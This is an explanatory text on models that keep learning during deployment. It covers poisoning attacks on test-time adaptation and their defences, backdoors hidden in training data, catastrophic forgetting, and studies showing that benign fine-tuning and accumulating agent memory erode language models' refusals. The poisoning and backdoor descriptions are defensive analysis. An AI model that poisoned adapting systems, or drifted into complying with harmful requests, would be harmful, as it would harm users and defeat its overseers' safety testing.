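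The attacker could see the model's current parameters and everyone else's images, as a malicious insider might. On ImageNet-C, a large set of corrupted photographs, the attacker controlled 10 images in a batch of 200 and tried to make the model give a chosen wrong answer for one other image. This worked in 93 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the adaptation method. In a separate test, 20 malicious images raised the simplest method's error rate on everyone else's images from 48 to 79 per cent.

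*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes a weaker attacker, who can upload images but can't see the model's parameters or its answers. The attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses and has data similar to the model's training data. In the worst case the paper highlights, 10 malicious images in a row cut accuracy on undegraded photographs from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent, while a locked copy would have stayed at 76.2.

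A smaller share of malicious inputs did less damage. When a fifth of the inputs were malicious, Tent, a widely used method that adjusts the model to be more confident in its answers, lost 2.9 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and 11.6 on low-contrast ones.

The order of the inputs also mattered. In one test on blurred photographs, the unadapted model was 58 per cent accurate. Cong and colleagues adapted it to 500 clean images and 500 malicious ones. Accuracy was 66 per cent when the clean images came last and 44 per cent when the malicious ones did. Enough clean images could therefore reverse the damage, but people whose images were misclassified in the meantime would already have received their results.

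### A more realistic attacker

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier studies might exaggerate the risk by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. The paper instead assumes an attacker who knows the model's initial parameters, as anyone would if a service started from a public model, but can't see its later parameters or other users' images. The attacker can see the model's answers to their own images.

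Su and colleagues made half of all inputs malicious by default, which favours the attacker, but they also tested smaller shares. These are the error rates on other users' images for three adaptation methods, under the more damaging of two attacks. The images come from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small degraded photographs. The unadapted model's error rate on them was 43.8 per cent.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 50% malicious |
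|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | about 20% | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA, which skips unreliable inputs | about 18% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR, which also limits the effect of noisy inputs | about 19% | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

An owner choosing between locking and adapting should compare these figures with the unadapted model's error rate of 43.8 per cent, not with the error rate when nobody attacks. Even Tent did slightly better than the unadapted model when 10 per cent of inputs were malicious, but it did much worse at 20 per cent. A straight line between those two results reaches the unadapted model's error rate at about 12 per cent. SAR still did much better than the unadapted model when half of the inputs were malicious.

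On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model was wrong 82 per cent of the time. All four adaptation methods tested made fewer errors than that under every attack, even though half of the inputs were malicious. Adaptation helped so much on these badly degraded images that the attacks couldn't cancel all of the improvement. Adaptation can help only a little on images like those the model was trained on, so an attack can leave the owner far worse off, as in Cong and colleagues' worst case.

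These experiments show how much damage an attack could do, but not how often anyone attempts one. They also used benchmark photographs, so the break-even share could be very different for a hospital or a bank.

### Defences and newer attacks

One defence is to replace the batch average with the median, the middle value. If an attacker controls m of n values and places each of them a distance L above the average of the honest ones, the overall average moves by

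(m/n) × L.

The attacker can make L as large as they like, so one bad value can move the average any distance. The median can't leave the range of the honest values unless the attacker controls at least half the batch. If the clinic kept its cut-off 0.74 above the median reading instead, the cut-off would still start at 37.6, but the pranksters would raise it by only about 0.06, and the clinic would miss about 3 per cent of fevers instead of 23.

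*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the median instead of the average inside neural networks. Its main tests assumed an attacker who knows the model, the defence, everyone's images and the correct answers. For the simplest adaptation method on ImageNet-C, with 10 per cent malicious images, the median cut the success rate of attacks on a chosen image from 98 per cent to less than 1 per cent. When the attacker tried to cause as many errors as possible, the error rate was 70 per cent with the median and 81 per cent with the average. When nobody attacked, the median raised the error rate by three points, from 66.6 to 69.6 per cent.

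The protection was weaker on CIFAR-10-C. When 40 per cent of the images were malicious, attacks on a chosen image still succeeded 38 per cent of the time. The guarantee about the median doesn't cover the whole defence, because Park and colleagues still used an average to measure the values' spread. They tried a median there too, but it made the model substantially less accurate.

Su and colleagues tested other defences on Tent, with half of the inputs malicious. Without a defence, their two attacks gave error rates of 74 and 54 per cent. Skipping inputs the model was unsure about reduced these to 36 and 46 per cent. Adding two more measures, requiring similar answers for altered copies of an image and averaging the model's parameters over many updates, brought both down to about 20 per cent, roughly the error rate with no attack. This is encouraging, but they did not report an attack designed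 to beat all three defences together.

Filtering by confidence can't be the only defence. Park and colleagues found that the model was often confident about malicious images. When they started with batches that were 20 per cent malicious, at least 15 per cent of the images left after two such filters were malicious. Cong and colleagues found that compressing, resizing or simplifying images didn't stop their attacks. Training the original model on malicious examples stopped them, but it lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

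Newer attacks are harder to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes one that affects only inputs carrying a marker chosen by the attacker, such as a patch on an object. The paper reports that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 90 per cent of marked inputs, while the overall mix of answers stayed close to normal, and that existing defences did little to stop the attack. A control chart that tracks the share of positive results would probably miss it.

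Their attack works only when the attacker's inputs are in the same batch as the victims'. An owner could therefore adapt a separate copy for each customer, so that an attacker could affect only their own copy. But the copies would then drift apart, which is the problem that worried Hatherley and Sparrow. Federated learning would avoid the drift, but it may let poison spread between sites. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes such a threat to federated systems that personalise models during use. Adapting to one input at a time also avoids the risk from shared batches, according to Wu and colleagues, but it is usually less accurate than adapting to batches.

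### How a locked model is exposed

Locking a model protects it from poisoned data that arrives during use, but its original training data may already have been poisoned. As Cong and colleagues note, developers often collect training data from the internet, in amounts too large to check by hand. An attacker who gets examples into that data can create a backdoor, which makes the model fail only on inputs with a particular marker. Ten thousand tests without a failure are almost no evidence against a backdoor if none of the test inputs carries the marker. Locking such a model leaves the backdoor in place for as long as the model is in service.

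Developers can filter the data before training, but attackers may adapt to the filter. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for image-and-text data against attackers who know how it works. For two types of attack, altering the malicious images to get past the filter weakened the attack so much that it succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time even without the filter. For a third type, the attack became harder to detect without losing effectiveness.

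An opponent also has time to study a locked model. Su and colleagues point out that many ways of finding deceptive inputs require querying the same unchanged model repeatedly. Suppose an opponent needs three weeks to find a weakness. If the owner replaces the model once a year, the opponent can exploit the weakness for the remaining 49 weeks. If the owner replaces it every four weeks and each version has different weaknesses, the opponent can exploit each version for only one week. The rapid decline of the Avast detectors suggests that malware writers take advantage of the time between replacements.

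Changing the model may help less than this calculation implies, because a new version can share the old one's weaknesses. Cong and colleagues made malicious images using one model, and the images also worked against models with a different design and different training data. Su and colleagues' attacker trained an imitation of the changing model from its answers, and attacks made with the imitation did about as much damage as attacks made with full access to the real model. An owner therefore shouldn't count on constant change for protection. Protection against a known weakness depends on how quickly the owner can release a tested repair, and a regulator's review may add to the delay.

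### What to check

The owner should first list everyone who can supply data the model will learn from. A public website accepts images from anyone. A hospital scanner may be open only to staff, although the attacker Wu and colleagues describe could be an insider. If the model learns from labelled outcomes, the list must include whoever supplies the labels, such as users who report a message as spam. It should also include anyone who can add to the stored notes that a locked chatbot uses, since an attacker could use those notes to influence the answers other people receive.

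The owner should work out the largest share of any one update that each supplier could provide. A daily average can understate this share. Suppose a service handles 10,000 images a day in batches of 200, and one person sends 100 of them. Those images are only 1 per cent of the day's total, but they make up half a batch if they all arrive together. A limit of two images per account per batch would keep each person's share to 1 per cent, as long as an attacker can't open more accounts. The owner can then run attacks at the largest plausible share and compare the adapted model's error rate with that of a locked copy.

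The last check is whether anyone reviews the data before the model trains on it. With continuous learning and test-time adaptation, people usually don't have time to do this. Scheduled retraining leaves time to trace where the data came from, remove suspicious cases and test the new version before release. Reviewers need to look for unusual patterns as well as wrong labels, since every label in the SpamBayes attack was correct. A test on ordinary cases can reveal general damage but is unlikely to find a backdoor whose marker the testers don't know, so tracing the data's source matters even when the new version passes.

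## Checking what further training erases

Training on new data can damage a model even if nobody has tampered with the data. The retrained chest X-ray models all got worse at their original hospitals. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it is trained on new data.

### Forgetting with one parameter

Suppose a taxi firm predicts journey times by multiplying the distance by θ minutes per kilometre. The best value of θ is 4 by day and 2 at night. For a journey of one kilometre, the squared error is (θ − 4)² by day and (θ − 2)² at night. The firm first trains on daytime journeys and gets θ = 4. It then trains only on night journeys, and each step moves θ in the direction that reduces the night error:

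θ ← θ − η × 2(θ − 2).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If η is 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. After ten steps θ is about 2.2, and the night error has fallen from 4 to 0.05. The daytime error has risen from 0 to 3.2, which no test on the night data could have detected.

A single parameter can't suit both day and night journeys, but adding a second one for night journeys would solve the problem. Large networks have a lot of this spare capacity. Many different parameter settings do equally well on an old task, so Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that a good setting for the new task probably lies close to the old setting. Ordinary training isn't designed to find that nearby setting, so a network can forget a task even when it has the capacity to retain it.

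### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old cases into the new training data. If the taxi firm trains on equal numbers of day and night journeys, θ settles at 3 and both errors are 1. Replay requires the owner to keep the old data, which may be patients' records. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the amount to store and replay grows with the number of tasks.

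Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, doesn't need the old data during new training. It adds a penalty for moving parameters that mattered to the old task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})².

L_B is the error on the new task, B, and θ*_{A,i} is the value of parameter i after training on the old task, A. F_i measures how sharply the error on A rises when parameter i changes, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In the taxi example F is 2, so with λ = 1 the penalty equals the daytime error and θ again settles at 3. In a real network the penalty only approximates the error on A, partly because it treats each parameter separately.

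A second example shows why the penalty has to differ between parameters. Suppose the old task depends heavily on θ₁ (F₁ = 20) and hardly at all on θ₂ (F₂ = 0.02). The new task only needs the sum of the two to rise by 1, and its error is the square of the shortfall. With λ = 1, and with the equal penalty set to 10 for each parameter, training ends here:

| Penalty | θ₁ moves | θ₂ moves | Share of the new task's rise achieved | Increase in old task's error |
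|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 2.50 |
| Equal for both | 0.14 | 0.14 | 29% | 0.20 |
| Weighted by F | 0.001 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 |

A network trained with the equal penalty learns less and forgets more than one trained with the weighted penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found much the same with networks that learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks. A network trained in the ordinary way never learned to play more than one of ten Atari games, while a network trained with the weighted penalty learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments and confirmed that the weighted penalty greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

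F is an average over the old cases, so a disease that appears in one record in 10,000 has little influence on it. The penalty may therefore let further training change the parameters that matter for that disease almost freely, which is a less obvious safety risk.

The third remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on both the old and new data. The new model learns all the tasks at the same time, so none overwrites the others. But the owner must keep all the data and pay for a full training run, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. The new model may also fail on different cases from the old one, even if its average accuracy is higher.

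Testing is still necessary with all of these remedies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that replay and penalties offer no formal guarantee, unlike the certified parameter ranges described earlier.

### When a model loses the ability to learn

Long training can also weaken a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike a network that forgets, one that has lost plasticity may still do well on old cases, but it improves too little when its owner updates it.

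*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a network can lose its ability to learn as training continues. The researchers trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Early on, networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

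In another experiment the researchers added new classes of image five at a time and kept training on the old ones. Once there were 100 classes, the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all of them. A simulated walking robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, even though its surroundings never changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. These results are a problem for the argument that the best agent never stops learning, because it assumes that the agent can still learn.

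Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss by resetting a small fraction of little-used units at each step. Penalising large parameters also helped in many cases.

These were small networks by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per turn. After each full rotation, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese.

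Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began after the first rotation for the smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a curve to the onset,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token turns and P the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about seven times as long. For a billion parameters the curve gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, though that is well beyond the sizes tested. The effect was small, and it also appeared in models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages.

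For most owners, loss of plasticity is a more distant problem than forgetting. A company that adds 10 million training tokens a month would take over 40 years to reach one 5-billion-token turn. If its language model has lost plasticity, most of the loss probably happened before the company received the model.

### Harmless training and safety behaviour

Developers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training. Customers then often fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of their own work. This can erase the refusals even when the skill they add has nothing to do with safety.

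Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The examples contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Training went through them five times in batches of 20, for only 25 updates. The researchers then gave each model a standard set of harmful requests and used another language model to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. They repeated the experiment on versions that had first been trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples. The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer.

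| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 with extra safety training | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 with extra safety training | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 |

An owner who re-tested only ordinary skills could have missed this. On a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Qwen2.5 scored 85.9 per cent before training on the 100 examples and 85.2 after. The owner probably would have noticed the change in Llama, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0.

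The models could still recognise a harmful request. Guo and colleagues copied the final-layer activity of a model with the extra safety training into the same model after the 100-example training. This restored 97 per cent of the earlier preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after that training, so an owner who finds the problem can repair it easily.

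Screening the new data is less promising. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters can remove openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless ones that weaken refusals. Earlier work described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. But when Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples that should have conflicted least with safety training, Llama still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests after training on them.

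Owners can also restrict what training changes. LoRA, a common technique, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. With LoRA, Llama gave unsafe answers to 2.4 per cent of requests after training on 100 examples, but to 44.8 per cent after 5,000. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 4.5 and 9.1 per cent. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic forgetting and adapts the established remedies.

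### How much depends on the settings

Fine-tuning may not have to be as destructive as these results suggest. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting in recent studies comes from training too aggressively. They taught Qwen2.5 to choose software tools and measured nine earlier abilities, including resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept scores on the old ones 9.27 points higher on average.

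Guo and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their ordinary fine-tuning, so a lower one might have preserved more refusals. We can't tell from Joshi and colleagues' headline figure, because it averages refusals with skills such as coding and mathematics.

Choosing training settings carefully didn't always prevent the loss of earlier abilities. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model on American bar-exam questions, the setting with the best overall balance raised its exam score by 23.3 points but lowered its score on earlier abilities by 9.9. Limiting that loss to 3 points reduced the exam gain to 7.3. Within the same limit, the model gained 18.5 points when it was trained on its own attempts, with guidance from a copy that could see the right answer.

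The researchers also looked for a warning sign that would appear during training, without running the old tests. They tracked how far the parameters moved and how the error on the new task fell, but neither clearly distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't. An owner therefore has to run the old tests to find out whether a model has forgotten badly.

The old tests can also miss losses if they check only multiple-choice or final answers. Most of the losses Joshi and colleagues saw were on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores held up fairly well. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on chemistry questions could keep giving good answers while they stopped producing valid written reasoning. Lower learning rates slowed this in some models but didn't prevent it, although the study ran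 each setting only once. An owner who relies on reading the reasoning to catch mistakes would lose that safeguard while the accuracy score stayed the same.

### Agents that change without retraining

Forgetting and weakened refusals can also appear in the language-model agents mentioned earlier, whose parameters stay fixed while their notes on past tasks accumulate.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven language models in this arrangement. The agents built up notes from harmless tasks only, such as using websites or doing simulated housework, and retrieved three notes at each step. The researchers then measured how often the agents complied with harmful instructions. On a web-browsing test, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A rise of six points could be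 chance, but the rate went up for all seven models on all three tests.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different kind of memory, GPT-4o complied with 51 per cent of the harmful instructions on the web test. When they replaced the notes with extra general instructions of the same length, it complied with 38 per cent, almost the same as with no memory, so longer prompts weren't the cause of the higher compliance.

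The most likely explanation is that the notes described how to finish tasks but never when to refuse one. For example, a note on lighting a stove could help the agent comply when someone asks it to start a fire. Some of the increase had a different cause. In the housework test, 39 per cent of the cases in which Claude became unsafe arose mainly because the notes corrected the format of its output. Without the notes, it had seemed safer in those cases only because formatting errors kept it from carrying out the instruction.

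Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The problem also persisted over time. Compliance stayed high throughout the online runs, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. These are benchmark results for models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may do better.

The change can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that in one simulated service job, an agent's safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

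Agents can also lose skills this way. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that new memories can push out or compete with useful old ones, so the agent gets worse at tasks it had mastered. Stored tools are another possible cause, since agents may write their own or, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) notes, adopt code from online repositories.

### Why locking the parameters isn't enough

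A rule that forbids changes to a model's parameters would permit all of this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent at step t as four parts:

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t).

An agent's parts are its parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. Locking the parameters leaves the other parts free to change. The survey recommends checking safety whenever any part changes, and again when the agent reuses what it stored. An owner who wants the benefits of a locked system therefore has to lock the memory and tools too, or treat additions to them as updates that need testing. Memory has one advantage over parameters, which is that an owner who kept a copy of the memory that passed the last test can restore it to undo everything the agent has picked up since.

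The opposite change, letting a model keep learning after release, causes a related problem for regulators. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that many current rules assume a model's abilities are mostly settled when its training ends. Developers test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before release. If the model keeps learning afterwards, as Cursor's code-completion tool already does, it could drift into unsafe behaviour because a user poisons it or it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

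This is more a forecast than a finding. Goemans and colleagues say that most language models are still static, largely because of catastrophic forgetting. They want to supplement rules about models, not abolish them, and suggest monitoring after release. The fine-tuning experiments make the second danger plausible, since 25 updates on harmless data were enough to cause it. The experiments don't show how quickly it would happen in a product whose developer kept replaying safety examples.

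### When forgetting is the aim

Sometimes the owner wants a model to forget an old rule, as when the diagnostic threshold for diabetes changes. Methods that prevent forgetting can then make the model harder to update. Replaying old cases with their old diagnoses teaches the outdated rule again, and penalizing changes to the model's parameters protects the ones that encode it.

Old test sets can also contain outdated answers. Suppose the new guideline changes the correct answer for 200 of 10,000 old cases. Scored against the old answers, a model that follows the guideline perfectly would get 98 per cent, while one that ignores it and reproduces every old answer would get 100. The owner should correct those 200 answers before testing and remove the outdated diagnoses from any replayed data. Somebody with medical knowledge should decide which answers to change, because otherwise it would be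 easy to dismiss any unwelcome loss as intended.

### The check

After any further training, the owner should re-run the full original test set, with the expected answers updated, before putting the new version into use. The set should include the rare cases and every safety test the old version had to pass. The owner should test an agent with its current memory and tools.

A random sample of the old tests is not a safe substitute for the full set. Suppose 40 of 10,000 test cases are patients with a rare disease, and the old version diagnosed 36 of them correctly but the new version diagnoses only 12. That lowers overall accuracy by 0.24 percentage points, which a small improvement on common diseases would hide. A random tenth of the test set would contain about four of these patients, too few to detect the drop reliably. Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine tests were enough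 to choose good training settings. Running fewer tests can save money during development, but the version the owner picks still needs the full set.

The owner should also compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old version refused 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one refuses 960. The average has improved, but the new version may have started refusing 40 requests and stopped refusing 30 others. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the rate of such losses during training, rather than constraining the average. Whatever the training method, someone should read those 30 cases before approving the update.

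## How a model adapts without labels, and why it can collapse

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, learning from unlabelled inputs. There is no time to compare the versions before and after an update case by case, and no correct answers to compare them against, so nobody finds out whether one update helped before the next one follows. Owners may accept this because they have no alternative. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tent* that a model may come without its training data, and that conditions can change before anyone has collected and labelled examples of the new ones.

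### Re-estimating the averages inside a network

An image classifier turns each picture into many internal values, grouped into channels that respond to patterns such as edges or patches of colour. Most classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale each channel so that later layers receive values in a familiar range:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β.

Here μ is the channel's average and σ its standard deviation, while γ and β scale and shift the result. In a locked model using batch normalisation, the most common kind in the experiments below, all four numbers come from training. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces μ and σ with those of the current batch, the group of inputs the model processes together.

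Suppose a channel averages 10 on clear photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. Fog halves every value and adds 8, so the average becomes 13 and the standard deviation 1. A photograph that would have given 12 in clear weather now gives 14. With the old statistics, it normalises to (14 − 10)/2 = 2. With the batch's own statistics, it normalises to (14 − 13)/1 = 1, which matches the clear photograph's normalised value of (12 − 10)/2 = 1.

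Like the thermometer cut-off that followed the average reading, this works only if the average moved because the measurements changed, not because different cases arrived.

### Making the model more confident

Tent, the method used in several of the poisoning experiments, also trains γ and β. A classifier gives each class c a probability y_c, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided the model is:

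H(y) = −Σ y_c log y_c.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Wang and colleagues chose to minimise it because confident predictions are more often correct, and because heavily degraded images produce higher entropy. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It recalculates μ and σ in every normalisation layer.
2. It classifies the images and gives out the answers.
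3. It calculates the entropy of those answers.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. It uses the new values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters. The rest stay fixed, including the final layer, which sets the boundaries between classes. Changing the scales and shifts can still alter any answer, because every image passes through them. *MixTTA* (2026) describes the same update for networks with group or layer normalisation. These layers compute their averages within a single image, so only γ and β need to change.

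On the most severely degraded images in CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues found that new statistics alone cut the error rate from 40.8 to 17.3 per cent, and Tent cut it to 14.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new statistics, which require no training.

### Why entropy can't tell right from wrong

Suppose a model in a wildlife camera sorts animals into foxes, dogs and cats. Given a photo of a dog, it assigns probabilities of 0.50 to fox, 0.40 to dog and 0.10 to cat. The table shows two ways the model could become more confident. The last column is the loss that training with labels would use, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Both columns use natural logarithms.

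| Output | Fox, dog, cat | Entropy | Loss, given that it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| More confident in dog | 0.08, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| More confident in fox | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.38 | 2.53 |

Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, because the formula doesn't depend on which class has the largest probability. The loss falls in one case and nearly triples in the other, but calculating it requires the label.

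Tent is also more likely to move towards fox, because fox already had the highest score. If a training step could adjust the three classes' scores directly, it would raise fox's score more than 11 times as much as dog's, and lower cat's.

*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways to lower entropy without learning anything. One is to inflate all the scores. Multiplying the camera's scores by ten raises its confidence in fox from 50 to 90 per cent without changing any answer, so accuracy stays the same but calibration gets much worse. The other is to push every input towards one dominant class, until the model gives the same confident answer to everything. Wang and colleagues knew that minimising entropy on a single prediction has a trivial solution of this kind, so they relied on sharing the parameters across a batch to prevent it. However, a shared shift can favour the same class for the whole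 batch.

### Why it helps at first

Tent can improve a model's accuracy even when it adapts only to images the model initially misclassified, so its gains don't depend entirely on confident, accurate answers helping to correct the doubtful ones. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on noisy photographs by removing every image the model had initially classified correctly, about 45 per cent of the total, and adapting to the rest. Accuracy on a separate set of images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. It rose by 7.9 points even after they removed every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses.

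They attribute the result to changes in the model's internal representations of the images. Lowering entropy pulls similar images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the training images of the same class, so the unchanged final layer classifies the images better than before. After many more updates the clusters drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls.

The clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98 per cent of cases, so tighter clusters don't show that adaptation is still helping. The number of updates before accuracy peaked varied with the data. Distance from the training images was a better indicator, but an owner without the training data can't measure it.

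### Learning from a slowly changing teacher

Another family of methods trains on pseudo-labels. If a model learned directly from its own latest predictions, one bad update would immediately affect the next set of labels. CoTTA, a widely used method, therefore keeps two copies of the model. The teacher labels each batch from altered versions of the images, the student learns to match those labels, and the teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's:

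θ_teacher ← mθ_teacher + (1 − m)θ_student.

A typical value of m is 0.999, so each update moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) expands this formula over n updates. The source model's weight in the average is m^n, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. With batches of 64, 5,000 updates take 320,000 images. The remaining weight belongs to past versions of the student, which learned from the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

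Averaging doesn't cancel errors that keep pointing in the same direction. If the student's parameters drift by the same amount at every update, the teacher eventually drifts at the same speed, about 1,000 updates behind. Sójka and colleagues conclude that a slow teacher delays the build-up of errors but doesn't prevent it. They compare it with a teacher whose parameters never change. A fixed teacher can still give the student wrong targets, but the student's errors can't make the teacher worse.

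*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that there is no universal theoretical guarantee for test-time adaptation, only results for particular methods and kinds of data. In one simple setting with two bell curves, pseudo-labels derived from the model's training loss can lead to the best possible rule, while hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the top class, can fail.

### Batches that give misleading averages

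Animals don't visit a camera in random order. Suppose one channel responds to reddish fur. Over a mixed batch it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 3, and a typical fox gives 8, which normalises to +2. If a family of foxes then fills whole batches by playing in front of the camera for an hour, the average becomes 8 and a typical fox normalises to 0, so the layer has subtracted the evidence that the animal is a fox.

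A larger batch doesn't help if the run of foxes is longer than the batch. The statistics then capture the class rather than the distribution shift, as Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) put it in *The Batch Size Can Be One*.

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives, so they work with batches of one. This is another problem for batch normalisation, because its averages then describe a single picture. If the picture is dark because it shows a black cat, the layer corrects for the darkness as if the camera had changed. Group and layer normalisation avoid this problem because the network already used single-image averages in training.

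Training on one image at a time is still risky with any kind of normalisation. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* that the model can't average out errors across several images before it updates. Each update takes effect immediately, and over thousands of updates the model can become overconfident in a few classes.

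When a batch mixes different conditions, its average may fit none of them. Suppose half the pictures come from a camera that raises a channel by 4 and half from one that lowers it by 4. The two shifts cancel in the average, so subtracting it corrects neither camera. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) links collapse in mixed streams to inputs the model is unsure about, because these can produce large and erratic updates. A method can skip such inputs, but Hwang and colleagues point out that it will still update on confident mistakes.

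Sudden changes cause trouble because γ and β always reflect earlier batches. When a delivery van leaves a tunnel, its camera system can recalculate μ and σ from the first bright batch, but γ and β are still tuned to the dark. Gradual change is easier to analyse, and the survey describes a proof that limits the error of one pseudo-label method when each change is small. But *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that in long tests with smoothly changing images, most published methods eventually became less accurate than the unadapted model, which is the usual meaning of collapse.

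### When classes merge before adaptation starts

A shift can also move one class's representations across the boundary into another class's region. The final layer doesn't change, so the model overpredicts the second class even before it adapts. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, call this prediction bias. They argue that it is the root cause of collapse, because minimising entropy then tightens the merged cluster instead of separating the two classes.

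They trained a model to recognise tumours on tissue slides from one hospital and tested it on slides from two others. They also took a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and tested it on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The table shows how often each model predicted one particular class.

| Test | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
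| Slides from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs in heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, the adapted model classified every slide as normal, so it missed every tumour. But the unadapted model was already unfit for use there. It predicted a tumour on only 15 per cent of slides when 50.4 per cent had one, so it missed at least 70 per cent of the tumours even if all its tumour predictions were correct. Locking the model would have prevented the collapse but still left most patients with tumours undiagnosed.

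The result from hospital 4 complicates the explanation. That model also started with a bias towards normal, but minimising entropy nearly removed it. Bias before adaptation is therefore a warning sign, but a few cases aren't enough to establish how much bias is too much.

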